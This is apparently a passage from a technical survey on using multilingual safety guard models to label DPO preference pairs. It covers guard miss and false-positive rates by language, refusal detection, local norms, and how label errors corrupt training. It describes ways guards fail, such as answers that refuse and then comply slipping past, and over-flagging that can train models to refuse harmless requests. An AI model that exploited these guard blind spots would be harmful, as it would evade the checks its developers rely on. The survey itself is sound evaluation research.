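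F1 alone doesn't show whether a guard is missing unsafe answers or flagging safe ones. About 17.5% of XSTest answers are unsafe, so PolyGuard-Qwen's English score could mean that it catches all of them and also flags 24% of the safe ones, or that it catches 46% and flags no safe ones. The first seems closer to the truth, because the labels in its training data tended towards "harmful", and it flagged 17% of the safe answers in BabelSafe, where most guards flagged none. Only a matched-pair test, with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, would show whether the question causes the false flags.

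The Chinese scores don't suggest that the fault comes from unfamiliarity with the language. PolyGuard-Qwen was trained on Chinese and still lost nine points, while Llama Guard 3, which doesn't officially support Chinese, lost two. The test has only about 78 unsafe answers, so small differences could be due to chance.

PolyGuard-Qwen was one of the two guards that filtered RefusEU. If it flagged some refusals because of the question, the pipeline lost good pairs but reversed none. A weaker influence from the question could do more harm, because the guard might still pass a clear refusal but flag a harmless reply that goes along with the request. RefusEU's rule would then keep the harmless reply as the rejected answer.

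### Recognising refusals

A separate refusal label can help when the safety label doesn't distinguish between two answers. If a guard flags both answers to the Wi-Fi question but marks only one as a refusal, the builder still knows which to choose. Qwen tested the refusal label of its four-billion-parameter guard on two English sets. On WildGuardTest, the guard found 98% of the refusals, but 17% of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals. On XSTest, the figures were 99% and 9%. Such mistakes matter most when the question is harmless, because the builder should then reject the refusal and could instead reject a helpful answer mislabelled as one.

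Some answers refuse and then comply, and these are unsafe despite the refusal. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that declines to help, then describes the usual method and sets out the steps. An earlier model in the HaloGuard line missed harmful answers that opened with just one sentence of refusal. A labeller that makes this mistake and also marks the answer as a refusal could put hacking steps in the chosen response.

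The team responded by training the English guard on answers that refuse and then comply, with a mark where the harmful content starts. PolyGuardMix has no such marks. If it contains a Hindi answer that declines and then lists the steps, the opening sentence is labelled unsafe, but the same sentence in a genuine refusal is labelled safe, so the multilingual guard would be trained on contradictory labels for the same text.

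Refusals in less common languages are also easy to miss. *HaloGuard 1.0* used language models to translate harmful prompts, and some refused in the target language. A search for English refusal phrases missed a refusal in Swahili, which passed through with a harmless label. The paper then used BGE-M3, a model that turns text in many languages into vectors, to compare each translation with 16 standard refusals, and dropped any text with a cosine similarity above 0.72. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61.

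A builder could use the same method on answers, but the gap might be narrower. The genuine texts here were mostly short prompts, whereas a long refusal that explains the risks, or an answer that refuses and then complies, could fall in between.

### Answers in another language or script

A model may answer a Hindi question in English, and a safety label doesn't record this. If the safe answer is a refusal in English and the unsafe one gives hacking steps in Hindi, a guard can label both correctly and the pair will still teach the model to switch to English. RefusEU uses a separate language filter to remove such pairs. Lenin and colleagues did not test how their guard labels answers in the wrong language. Each of its training examples is in a single language, so a Hindi question with an English answer would be new to it.

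A guard can also learn to associate a script with harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes an early design in which the team translated only harmful prompts into other languages. Non-Latin script alone then raised the unsafe score, and the guard flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The team fixed this by translating matching harmless prompts as well.

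That guard judges prompts, but a response guard trained on similarly lopsided data could learn the same association. When both answers are in Chinese, the script raises both scores, and the pair is lost as preference data. When the refusal is in Chinese and the harmful answer is in English, the script raises only the refusal's score. The guard could then flag the refusal and pass the harmful answer, which would reverse the preference label.

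Text that mixes languages is harder to filter. The Wi-Fi question is in Hindi but uses Latin letters and several English words. The translation instructions for *HaloGuard 1.0* required the Devanagari script for Hindi and ruled out this style, so the guard's translated training data probably contains few examples of it. A language filter might also reject a good answer in this style because it doesn't look like Hindi.

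Some reasoning models also mix languages, reasoning in English before answering in the user's language. The builder has to decide whether the guard should judge the whole output or only the final answer. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard only on final answers, and point out that a long passage weighing a harmful request before declining it is a different kind of input.

### Answers that make no sense

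When a model handles a language badly, its answer may be incoherent, and so neither a refusal nor harmful. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* shows how much this can distort a safety score. It tested Qwen-3-8B on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Before the study's training, the model's attack success rate was 14% in English and 95% in Swahili.

GPT-4o, the judge, sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. An answer is invalid if it isn't a natural sentence or has nothing to do with the question. The study counts both unsafe and invalid answers as successful attacks, so its Swahili results don't show that the model helps with almost any harmful request in that language.

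The study reports separate figures for unsafe and invalid answers for two versions of the model trained with its own method, but not for the untrained model. One version had an attack success rate of 63.8%, of which 57.1 points were invalid answers and 6.7 were unsafe. For the other, invalid answers made up 61.0 points and unsafe answers again made up 6.7.

The study also prints one of the untrained model's Swahili answers, which repeats a short phrase over and over. The user had asked how much to charge for selling a daughter for sex, and the model's English reasoning treated this as a question about money for a wedding. The study marks that reasoning as unsafe, but it looks more like a failure to understand Swahili. Most of the answers behind the 95% figure were probably incoherent too, though the share is unknown.

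The Swahili result also raises the model's average attack success rate, which is 21.7% across all ten languages but would be 13.5% without Swahili. According to the study, the problem is specific to Qwen models in Swahili, and unsafe answers account for most of the attack success rate in other models and languages.

People checked a sample of the judge's labels for the trained models and agreed with more than 97% of them. However, they read machine translations into English, which can make broken Swahili look better or worse than it is. They also agreed with each other less often on invalid answers (90%) than on safe or unsafe ones (about 96%).

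A guard with only two labels must call an incoherent answer either safe or unsafe. "Safe" is the natural label because the text contains nothing dangerous, but choosing that answer over a fluent harmful one teaches the model to prefer nonsense. If the guard labels it unsafe, the incoherent answer becomes the rejected one, and the model may learn to write better Swahili but learns little about harm. The MSafeTemp rule accepts only a refusal as the chosen answer to a harmful prompt, which keeps nonsense from being chosen as long as the labeller recognises refusals reliably.

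A simple filter can catch the worst cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* found repeated text in about 27% of one provider's Yoruba translations, which its refusal detector had missed. It dropped any text of eight or more words in which fewer than 40% of the words were distinct or a two-word sequence appeared at least four times. These limits suit short prompts, but a good answer of several hundred words can easily repeat "of the" four times, so a builder would have to loosen them. The filter also can't detect a fluent answer to the wrong question.

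Detecting that requires a judge that understands the language. In an Amharic trial, the same team used a language model to check whether 30 translations had kept the harmful intent of the English prompts. The model rejected 29 translations that a manual review found accurate.

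## Do the labels fit local harms and norms?

A guard model can handle a language well and still label an answer differently from the people who speak it. Sometimes it doesn't recognise a regional slur, an extremist group or a local law. In other cases, its policy allows something that speakers find unacceptable or forbids something they accept. More data about the country would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement about the policy.

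Two Thai examples illustrate the difference. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) reports two English prompts that Thai annotators considered harmful but Llama Guard 3 labelled safe. One asks for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival does not disturb flights. Lanterns can endanger aircraft, so the post would be dangerous misinformation, but a guard needs that fact to flag it. The other asks for text mocking the Siriraj Museum in Bangkok as creepy and not worth visiting. A missing fact is less likely to explain this error. The annotators found the mockery unacceptable, but Llama Guard 3 has no rule against insulting a museum.

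Aakanksha and colleagues drew a related distinction for the Aya safety pairs between global harms, such as breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and local harms, which depend on a particular culture or history. A prompt can mention local things and still describe a global harm. A request for a fake Aadhaar card, for example, refers to an Indian identity document, but every country forbids forging identity papers.

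### What local names change

Neuwinger and colleagues measured how local names affect chat models, not guard models. For each language, they had a language model write a "cultural card" of local groups, organisations, events, concepts and institutions. They filled the same harmful templates with either generic terms or entries from the card. For example, a template about recruiting for an extremist group could name a locally active group.

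Local names lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on prompts from HarmBench and for six of seven on prompts from WildGuardMix. For Llama-3.3-70B on HarmBench, the rate fell from 5.3% with translated prompts to 2.6% with localised ones, but for Apertus-8B it rose from 10.1% to 12.2%.

Some of this difference came from rephrasing around the new name. With the wording held fixed, the two kinds of prompt broke models about equally often, but both kinds broke only 40% to 45% of the behaviours that at least one of them broke. If each kind broke 100 behaviours, about 60 would be the same.

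Local names may not expose gaps in a model's knowledge of a culture, because almost any change of term might have a similar effect. In the same experiments, most unsafe answers came from templates that produced them with only some terms, and testing one term per template missed about half of the vulnerable templates. A fairer comparison would measure how much two sets of generic terms overlap.

The judge could also distort the result, because GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is itself a guard model. If it fails to recognise a local group, it may label a harmful answer about that group as safe, which would make the localised prompts look less effective than they are. Two judges from another model family gave results in the same direction on 5,000 answers, but they could also fail to recognise some of the same groups.

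The team also asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check the prompts, and received 15 sets of ratings in 11 languages, totalling 600 judgements. The experts gave the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They rejected far more of the benign labels than of the harmful ones, often because they thought a softened or fictional version of a request was still harmful. The 11 languages had only one or two raters each, too few to show how much speakers of the same language agree. Most of the dataset's languages had no raters.

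Localised prompts also keep their English labels, and Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local name can make a prompt more severe than its label suggests. A binary label would still be correct if a harmful prompt became more severe, but it would be wrong if localisation made the prompt harmless. For example, a question about where to buy khat, a stimulant leaf, concerns an illegal drug in the United States but an ordinary market purchase in Ethiopia.

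### Guards and local taboos in Southeast Asia

Tasawong and colleagues tested guards directly, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Their benchmark has three parts:

- **General harms.** Annotators corrected machine translations of 600 questions and answers from English safety datasets.
- **Local subjects.** Native speakers wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about the same local subject, such as a festival or a public figure. The prompts cover 1,338 topics.
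- **Local taboos.** The team listed things people should not do in each country and generated requests that encourage or explain them. GPT-4o answered in English, and translators put the requests and answers into the local language. Four annotators labelled each text safe, sensitive or harmful.

The general part provides response error rates for several languages that the translated benchmarks leave out. The published F1 scores and false-positive rates imply these miss rates:

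| Language | Llama Guard 3, 8B: miss rate | False-positive rate | PolyGuard-Qwen: miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 7% | 11% | 32% |
| Indonesian | 33% | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Vietnamese | 34% | 8% | 14% | 30% |
| Tamil | 35% | 8% | 32% | 27% |
| Tagalog | 36% | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Malay | 36% | 7% | 16% | 29% |
| Thai | 37% | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Burmese | 56% | 7% | 27% | 40% |

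Llama Guard 3 misses over half of the harmful Burmese answers, while PolyGuard-Qwen flags far more safe answers than Llama Guard 3 in every language. About 100 of the 349 safe answers in each language respond to a harmful question, so PolyGuard-Qwen may again be flagging some of them because of the question.

Guards could still separate harmful prompts from safe ones on local subjects. Tasawong and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds (100 is perfect). In the Southeast Asian languages, Llama Guard 3 scored 95.7 on prompts about local subjects and 90.4 on general prompts. This means it gave nearly all the harmful local prompts higher scores than the safe ones. But about 46% of those harmful prompts still scored below its usual threshold, so it didn't flag them.

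Local taboos were much harder to label than general harms. The taboo answers also exist in English, so the test can separate the effect of language from that of subject. Averaged over all the models tested, scores on general answers were 5.7 points lower in the local languages than in English. Even in English, scores were 21.0 points lower on taboo answers than on general ones. The published drop for taboo prompts is larger, at about 36 points, but this is partly because only 22% of those prompts count as harmful, compared with 58% of the general ones, and the score falls when harmful examples are rarer. The harmful shares of taboo and general answers are almost the same.

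Much of the remaining drop is a disagreement about policy. The team scored "sensitive" answers as harmful, and these made up about 85% of the taboo answers counted as harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged about a third of the taboo answers labelled harmful and a tenth of those labelled sensitive, as calculated from the published scores for the local languages. In the general part, it flagged about 62% of harmful answers. Missing knowledge could explain its lower rate on the clearly harmful taboo answers, although there were only about 90 of them. It may have been following its rules when it left most sensitive answers unflagged, since annotators used that label for texts that might upset some people without hurting anyone.

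The annotators also disagreed more about sensitive texts than about safe or harmful ones. For example, some considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe, and others considered it unsafe. Ideally, a guard would give such texts a middling score, so that a builder could find them and ask a person to judge them. The three models that Tasawong and colleagues examined usually scored them confidently as safe or harmful.

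The team also told general models to consider the norms of the country in question. This raised the score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, by 3.2 points on taboo answers in the local languages. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o gained less than one point each, perhaps because the instruction is of little use to a model that doesn't know the local norms.

### Rules written for African users

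A builder could instead give the guard the local rules. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They started with questions about local problems from a Google project. The questions were written by 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts from six African countries. One question from Nigeria is about a belief that being young protects smokers from the health risks.

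For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote conversations in which the assistant either followed the rules or broke at least one. Google Translate produced the African versions, and an automatic quality filter left 2,307 test items. The F1 scores for a selection of models were:

| Model | Everything in English | Conversation translated, rules in English | Both translated |
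|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 87% | 70% | 67% |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82% | 68% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98% | 83% | 81% |

The English column mostly tests whether a guard applies the supplied rules. Llama Guard 3 handles English well, so its 50% suggests it was applying its own categories instead. Its score changes when only the language of the rules changes, which suggests the rules were in its input, but it wasn't trained to apply rules of this kind. DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which were trained to apply written rules, score much higher. If about half of the conversations break a rule, as the design implies, flagging everything would score 67%. With both parts translated, none of the first four guards in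 the table scores higher than that.

In the other columns, gpt-oss-safeguard scores 12 points lower when the conversation is translated, and another seven points lower when the rules are translated too. Poor translation may explain part of the second drop, since machine translation was much worse for the rules than for the conversations. Before filtering, the Igbo conversations had an average quality score of 92% and the Igbo rules 43%. A builder may therefore do better to keep the rules in English. Results also varied by language. With everything translated, selected models misclassified 24% of the Swahili items and 44% of the Nyanja ones, though only 39 Nyanja items remained after filtering.

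GPT-5 wrote the rules for the questions that the local experts had written. The benchmark is therefore useful for measuring whether a guard can apply rules designed for Nigeria or Kenya, but it doesn't measure whether Nigerians or Kenyans would accept those rules. Four volunteers each checked 20 translated items for meaning and cultural fit, in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa.

### The "controversial" label and political content

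Qwen handles policy disagreement with a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. Adding the label raised the four-billion-parameter guard's best F1 by about ten points on ToxicChat prompts and five on Aegis prompts, but by no more than about two points on any of six English tests of ordinary responses. Qwen also reports that benchmarks disagree less about responses than about prompts, which helps with labelling preference pairs because they compare responses.

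A builder still has to map three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe) to two slots (chosen and rejected). In strict mode, a safe answer is chosen over a controversial one. In loose mode, those two answers don't form a pair, but a controversial answer is chosen over an unsafe one. Dropping every controversial answer avoids both results but leaves no training data on the subjects where people disagree.

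Guards disagree most on political content. Qwen tested several on its own Chinese dataset of 4,038 responses about politically sensitive topics, half labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 28.0%, WildGuard 17.7% and PolyGuard-Qwen 46.5%. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 90.4% in strict mode and 85.3% in loose mode.

Part of this difference comes from the models' policies. Qwen's policy has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. The closest of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories are defamation and elections. If a response spreads a falsehood about a historical event without defaming a living person or misleading voters, Llama Guard 3 can correctly label it safe under its own policy, but that counts as an error on Qwen's test.

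Two other results point to policy. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 89.4%, far above rival guards more than ten times its size. The rivals can also process Chinese, as the results for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on the Chinese version of XSTest show. Skill may still account for some of the gap, since recognising a political falsehood requires knowledge of Chinese politics. Measuring how much would require giving the same written rule to a guard that accepts one, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and running it on the same responses.

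Qwen3Guard's written definition covers only false statements, but the test is an in-house dataset, so outsiders can't easily check whether that dataset also counts accurate criticism of a government as harmful. Anyone who used Qwen3Guard to label Chinese preference data would be adopting its treatment of such criticism without knowing what that treatment was.

### One standard or several?

There is a good case for using one standard in every language. The same answer gets the same label in Thai and in English, so users can't get around a rule by switching languages, and an auditor has only one policy to read. A common standard can also protect people whom a local majority dislikes.

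A common standard usually comes from an American or Chinese company. Abdullahi and colleagues argue that regions should have some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable. Local rules can also reflect the law and common practice. An assistant in Thailand should know that insulting the royal family can have legal consequences, and one in Ethiopia has no reason to treat a question about khat as being about a drug crime.

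For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 2,514 prompts, of which 1,042 concern specifically Indonesian matters such as ethnic stereotypes, local religions and the supernatural. They also had 500 prompts translated into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and native speakers corrected the translations. GPT-4o judged the answers of ten chat models. SahabatAI, a model made for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers to 14% of the prompts in formal Indonesian, 27% in Javanese and 35% in Sundanese, so testing only in formal Indonesian would have missed most of the problem.

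The same standard counts any answer that supports a region's separation from Indonesia as harmful. For some categories, an answer also counted as unsafe if GPT-4o judged that publishing it would risk breaking government policies or laws. If a builder used these rules to label preference pairs, a refusal would be preferred over an essay setting out the case for Papuan independence. Some Indonesians would want that, but many Papuans presumably would not, and the trained model would apply the state's position to both groups.

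Local standards can introduce prejudice into the labels in the same way. The instructions for the taboo part of SEA-SafeguardBench define a text as harmful if it conflicts with the country's traditions or culture. The annotators were students at leading universities, and a majority vote decided each label. Under such a rule, a defence of an unpopular minority's customs could be labelled harmful because most annotators disliked those customs.

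Laws also differ between countries, and a guard receives only text. SEA-SafeguardBench uses Singapore's norms for Tamil, although most Tamil speakers live in India, and UbuntuGuard's Swahili items all concern Kenya, although Tanzanians speak Swahili too. A builder who wants local labels therefore has to choose a country as well as a language.

A single standard seems clearly better for global harms such as robbery, because few people anywhere want a chatbot to give instructions for it. For local harms, the best approach depends on whether the guard is filtering a chatbot or labelling its training data. A company can run a filter with Kenyan rules in Kenya and Tanzanian rules in Tanzania, but a preference pair trains one judgement into a model that people in both countries will use. Where the two countries' rules conflict, it may be better to leave the pair out.

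## What do labelling errors do to a set of preference pairs?

A preference pair depends on two labels, so a guard's error on either one can make the pair wrong. How often this happens depends on the guard's error rates and on how many of the model's answers are unsafe.

### From error rates to faulty pairs

Suppose a builder samples several answers to each prompt, has a guard label them, and pairs answers labelled safe with answers labelled unsafe. Let $u$ be the share of sampled answers that are truly unsafe, $m$ the guard's miss rate and $f$ its false-positive rate. Of all the sampled answers, the guard rightly passes a share $(1-u)(1-f)$ and wrongly passes $um$. It rightly flags $u(1-m)$ and wrongly flags $(1-u)f$. Chosen answers come from the passed ones and rejected answers from the flagged ones, so

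$$a = \frac{um}{um + (1-u)(1-f)}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-u)f}{(1-u)f + u(1-m)}$$

where $a$ is the unsafe share of the chosen answers and $b$ the safe share of the rejected ones. If the guard's errors on the two answers are independent, and $u$ is the same for every prompt, a share $(1-a)(1-b)$ of the pairs are right. A share $ab$ are reversed, with an unsafe answer chosen over a safe one. The remaining pairs contain two unsafe answers, with share $a(1-b)$, or two safe ones, with share $(1-a)b$.

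The table sets $u$ at 30% and uses the error rates that Lenin and colleagues measured for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly.

| | English | Thai | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers that are unsafe | 2.0% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Rejected answers that are safe | 10.3% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Right pairs | 87.9% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Pairs of two safe answers | 10.1% | 19.8% | 25.0% |
| Pairs of two unsafe answers | 1.8% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
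| Reversed pairs | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

This example is constructed, and nobody has counted these pairs in a real dataset. The 30% is an assumption, and the error rates are probably too low for other text because of the guard's extra training. The share of correct pairs would be 84% with the guard's average error rates across all 17 languages, but only 68% with its average rates from before the extra training.

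In all three languages the rejected answers contain more mistakes than the chosen ones. Safe answers outnumber unsafe ones by more than two to one here, so even a modest false-positive rate produces a lot of false flags. The balance changes with $u$, as the Hindi rates show:

| Unsafe share of sampled answers | Right | Two safe answers | Two unsafe answers | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 58% | 1% | 1.6% |
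| 30% | 65% | 25% | 7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 68% | 11% | 17% | 2.9% |

In English, 69% of pairs would be right if 10% of the model's answers were unsafe, and 91% if 50% were. A model that already has safety training may give an unsafe answer only 3% of the time. At that rate, 84% of the rejected answers in Hindi and 61% in English would be safe. A builder who wants to improve a fairly safe model with its own answers therefore needs a guard with a much lower false-positive rate than one who starts with an unsafe model.

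The ratio of reversed pairs to correct ones is $mf / \big((1-m)(1-f)\big)$, or about 1 to 24 in Hindi and 1 to 420 in English. This ratio doesn't depend on $u$, so sampling from a less safe model changes how many pairs contain two answers of the same kind but doesn't improve the ratio.

Real prompts also differ in how often they lead to unsafe answers. Suppose the model always refuses half the prompts and answers the other half unsafely 60% of the time. The average rate of unsafe answers is still 30%, but with two answers per prompt and the Hindi error rates, the share of right pairs falls from 65% to 45%. Every pair from the prompts the model always refuses consists of two refusals, one of which the guard has wrongly flagged.

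### When the guard makes the same mistake on both answers

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because both answers respond to the same question and often share much of their vocabulary. Take a prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer. The guard orders the pair correctly or reverses it with these probabilities:

$$\text{right: } (1-m)(1-f) - c, \qquad \text{reversed: } mf - c$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the guard flags both answers, minus the probability expected if its errors were independent. When the guard tends to flag both answers or pass both, $c$ is positive, and the dataset loses equal numbers of correct and reversed pairs. This makes the dataset smaller, but a larger share of the remaining pairs is correct.

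The early English version of HaloGuard 2.0 is an extreme case. On the 332 matched pairs, independent errors at its overall rates would have produced about 107 correct pairs and 61 reversed ones, so more than a third of the finished pairs would have been reversed. The guard actually produced 46 correct pairs and no reversed ones.

Shared errors also prevent some pairs in which both answers are actually safe. If a guard wrongly flags one refusal because the question looks harmful, it will probably flag the other refusal too, and the builder gets no pair.

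The term $c$ can also be negative, for example when a guard associates the script of one answer with harm. Such errors produce more reversed pairs than the calculation that assumes independent errors predicts. Before relying on that calculation, a builder would need to know whether the guard's mistakes come mainly from the question or from features that differ between the answers.

### What each kind of faulty pair teaches

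With a reversed pair for the Wi-Fi question, DPO makes the hacking steps more likely relative to the refusal.

SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that stores a safety label with each answer, is meant to repair such pairs. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) describes it as swapping the two answers if the preferred one is unsafe and the other safe, and discarding the pair if both are unsafe. This is useful when the original preference came from people judging helpfulness. But when one guard's labels determined the preference, SafeDPO makes no swaps, because the same labels can't reveal a mistake. SafeDPO also requires a wider gap between the answers when their safety labels differ, an addition that *BSO* (2026) calls heuristic. If the guard has wrongly flagged the rejected answer, this addition gives the faulty pair more weight.

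When both answers in a pair are unsafe, the pair contains no refusal for the model to learn from. For example, if the guard flags a blunt list of hacking steps but passes a friendly one, training on the pair teaches the model to give the steps in a friendly tone, which is the kind of harmful answer the guard misses.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) treats a pair as a weak or misleading signal for DPO if the chosen answer is unsafe or the two answers differ little in safety. Its method gives each answer a risk score and keeps a pair only if the gap between the scores is large enough and the chosen answer's score is low enough. If the guard supplies those scores, the filters can remove answers it labelled with low confidence, but they keep the ones it mislabelled with high confidence.

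When both answers in a pair are safe but the guard flags one as unsafe, the effect depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and the guard flags the correct command because of the word "kill", the pair may teach the model to refuse. If the prompt is harmful and both answers are refusals, the pair may have little effect, since it only ranks one refusal above another.

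Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that such pairs can do serious harm. They sampled two answers to each harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, an English safety benchmark, from the model they were about to train. A judge model identified refusals, which were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the answers when both were refusals or both were not. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates also fell when the team trained only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

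The cause is what Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so training can reduce the loss while both become less likely. When the answers are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one, and the lost probability goes to other answers, which may include harmful ones. In a version of the experiment with one-word answers, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

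The team derived a score that predicts how badly a pair will behave. For each answer, it adds up the internal vectors that the model computes at each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums for the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Training on pairs with higher scores reduced the chosen answer's probability more. A length-adjusted version of the score tended to be higher for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals than for pairs with one of each. When the team trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose.

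These results come from two fairly small models and English prompts. The share of double refusals was also much higher than the 25% of safe pairs in the Hindi illustration, and it isn't clear how many such pairs it takes to cause a drop. But if only 10% of the sampled answers are unsafe, the Hindi share rises to 58%, not far below the level in the experiment. Displacement also occurs without faulty pairs. Cherednichenko and Klypa saw the probability of chosen answers fall when they trained Gemma 2 with DPO and with SafeDPO on an established safety dataset.

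In their experiments, Razin and colleagues also prevented the drop in refusals by adding a term that directly rewards the chosen answer. Neuwinger and colleagues added such a term for MSafeTemp. But the term also rewards wrongly chosen answers, which make up about one in ten chosen answers in the Hindi illustration.

Research outside safety suggests that ties do less harm. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added pairs of nearly equal quality to training data for translation and summarisation. The resulting models did worse at the task but stayed closer to their starting point. In theory, an ideal DPO model leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers unchanged. This is consistent with the fall in refusals, because two refusals can both become rarer while their ratio stays the same. The theory also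 assumes that each answer is equally likely to be labelled the better one, but a guard may consistently flag the refusal that explains the crime and pass the one that says only "I can't help with that".

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a guard reverses 4% of the pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer, as in the Hindi illustration. If these reversals are random, more data can make up for them. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a simplified language model trained on pairs that are each flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. Its bound on the trained model's error is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. A flip rate of 4% therefore raises the bound about as much as losing 15% of the data would, and about 18% more pairs would offset it.

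That guarantee applies to a loss that corrects for the flips. Plain DPO has no such correction, and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) identifies flipped labels as a particular weakness of it. A common remedy is label-smoothed DPO, also called conservative DPO. It mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the swapped pair:

$$\text{loss} = -(1-\varepsilon) \log \sigma(d) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-d), \qquad d = \beta\, h(x, y_w) - \beta\, h(x, y_l)$$

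Here $d$ is the same difference as in the ordinary DPO loss, which is the special case $\varepsilon = 0$. Smoothing changes a pair's weight in training from $\sigma(-d)$ to $\sigma(-d) - \varepsilon$. The weight reaches zero when the model prefers the chosen answer with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and beyond that point training lowers $d$. With $\varepsilon$ at 4%, this happens when $d$ is about 3.2. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as aiming at a preference of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainty.

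Smoothing assumes that every pair has the same chance of being flipped, whatever it contains, and that this chance is below one half. The builder also has to know the rate or find it by trial. Even then, Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean data. Their unbiased version gives each pair the weight $\sigma(-d) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it raises the weight, whereas smoothing lowers it. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with random flips in which smoothing made results worse about as often as it made them better.

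Guard-labelled pairs fit the assumption poorly because most of the faulty ones aren't reversed. In the Hindi illustration, fewer than 3% of all pairs are reversed, while 32% contain two answers of the same kind, such as two refusals, and swapping those doesn't correct the pair.

A guard's errors also depend on the text. Suppose 400 of 10,000 pairs are reversed. If the errors are spread evenly across subjects, about 96% of the pairs on each subject are right, and a model that learns the majority preference learns the right one. But suppose all 400 concern drug slang that the guard misclassifies, and only 500 pairs cover that subject. Then 80% of those pairs favour the harmful answer, and more pairs from the same guard would only make the model more confident in that preference. Label smoothing at the overall error rate of 4% would barely help, since it would lower the model's target preference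 for the harmful answer from 80% to only 77.6%.

The same thing happens when a builder pools languages. With equal numbers of English and Hindi pairs, the average flip rate would be about 2%, which is nine times the true rate for English and half the true rate for Hindi.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reject the single flip rate for similar reasons, although they were thinking of human annotators. They give each pair its own flip probability, $\varepsilon_x$. If $p$ is the true probability that the first answer is better, the probability that the label favours it is

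$$(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

A pair with $\varepsilon_x$ at one half then has no influence on training, and above one half the training direction reverses, which is the right correction for the drug-slang pairs. Estimating $\varepsilon_x$ is difficult. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the length of the answers, how predictable they are to the model, and how strongly the model currently prefers one to the other. None of these measures directly records the language or the type of harm. If the model doesn't understand the slang either, they would also give little indication that the labels are wrong.

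### Requiring two guards to agree

A builder can remove many errors by keeping an answer only if two guards give it the same label. The next table assumes two answers per prompt, $u$ at 30%, and a second guard that has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the guards disagree | 9% | 26% |
| Right pairs with one guard | 88% | 65% |
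| Right pairs with two guards | 99% | 92% |
| Pairs lost by requiring agreement | 20% | 52% |

The second guard improves the Hindi pairs most, but it also removes half of them. Many of the lost pairs were faulty, though the rule also discards 32% of the correct pairs in Hindi and 9% of those in English. If the builder started with equal numbers of prompts in the two languages, Hindi would end up with about 40% fewer pairs than English. Within each language, more pairs would be lost on the subjects and styles where the guards disagree most, such as slang or local taboos, so the model would get less training on them.

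A small loss doesn't prove that the guards are accurate, because two guards that make identical mistakes never disagree. When Krasnodębska and colleagues compared labellers on the questions for RefusEU, agreement scores were more stable in lower-resource languages, including Lithuanian, Latvian and Slovak. Neither of RefusEU's guards lists any of these three as a supported language, so the stability could reflect either good transfer or shared mistakes.

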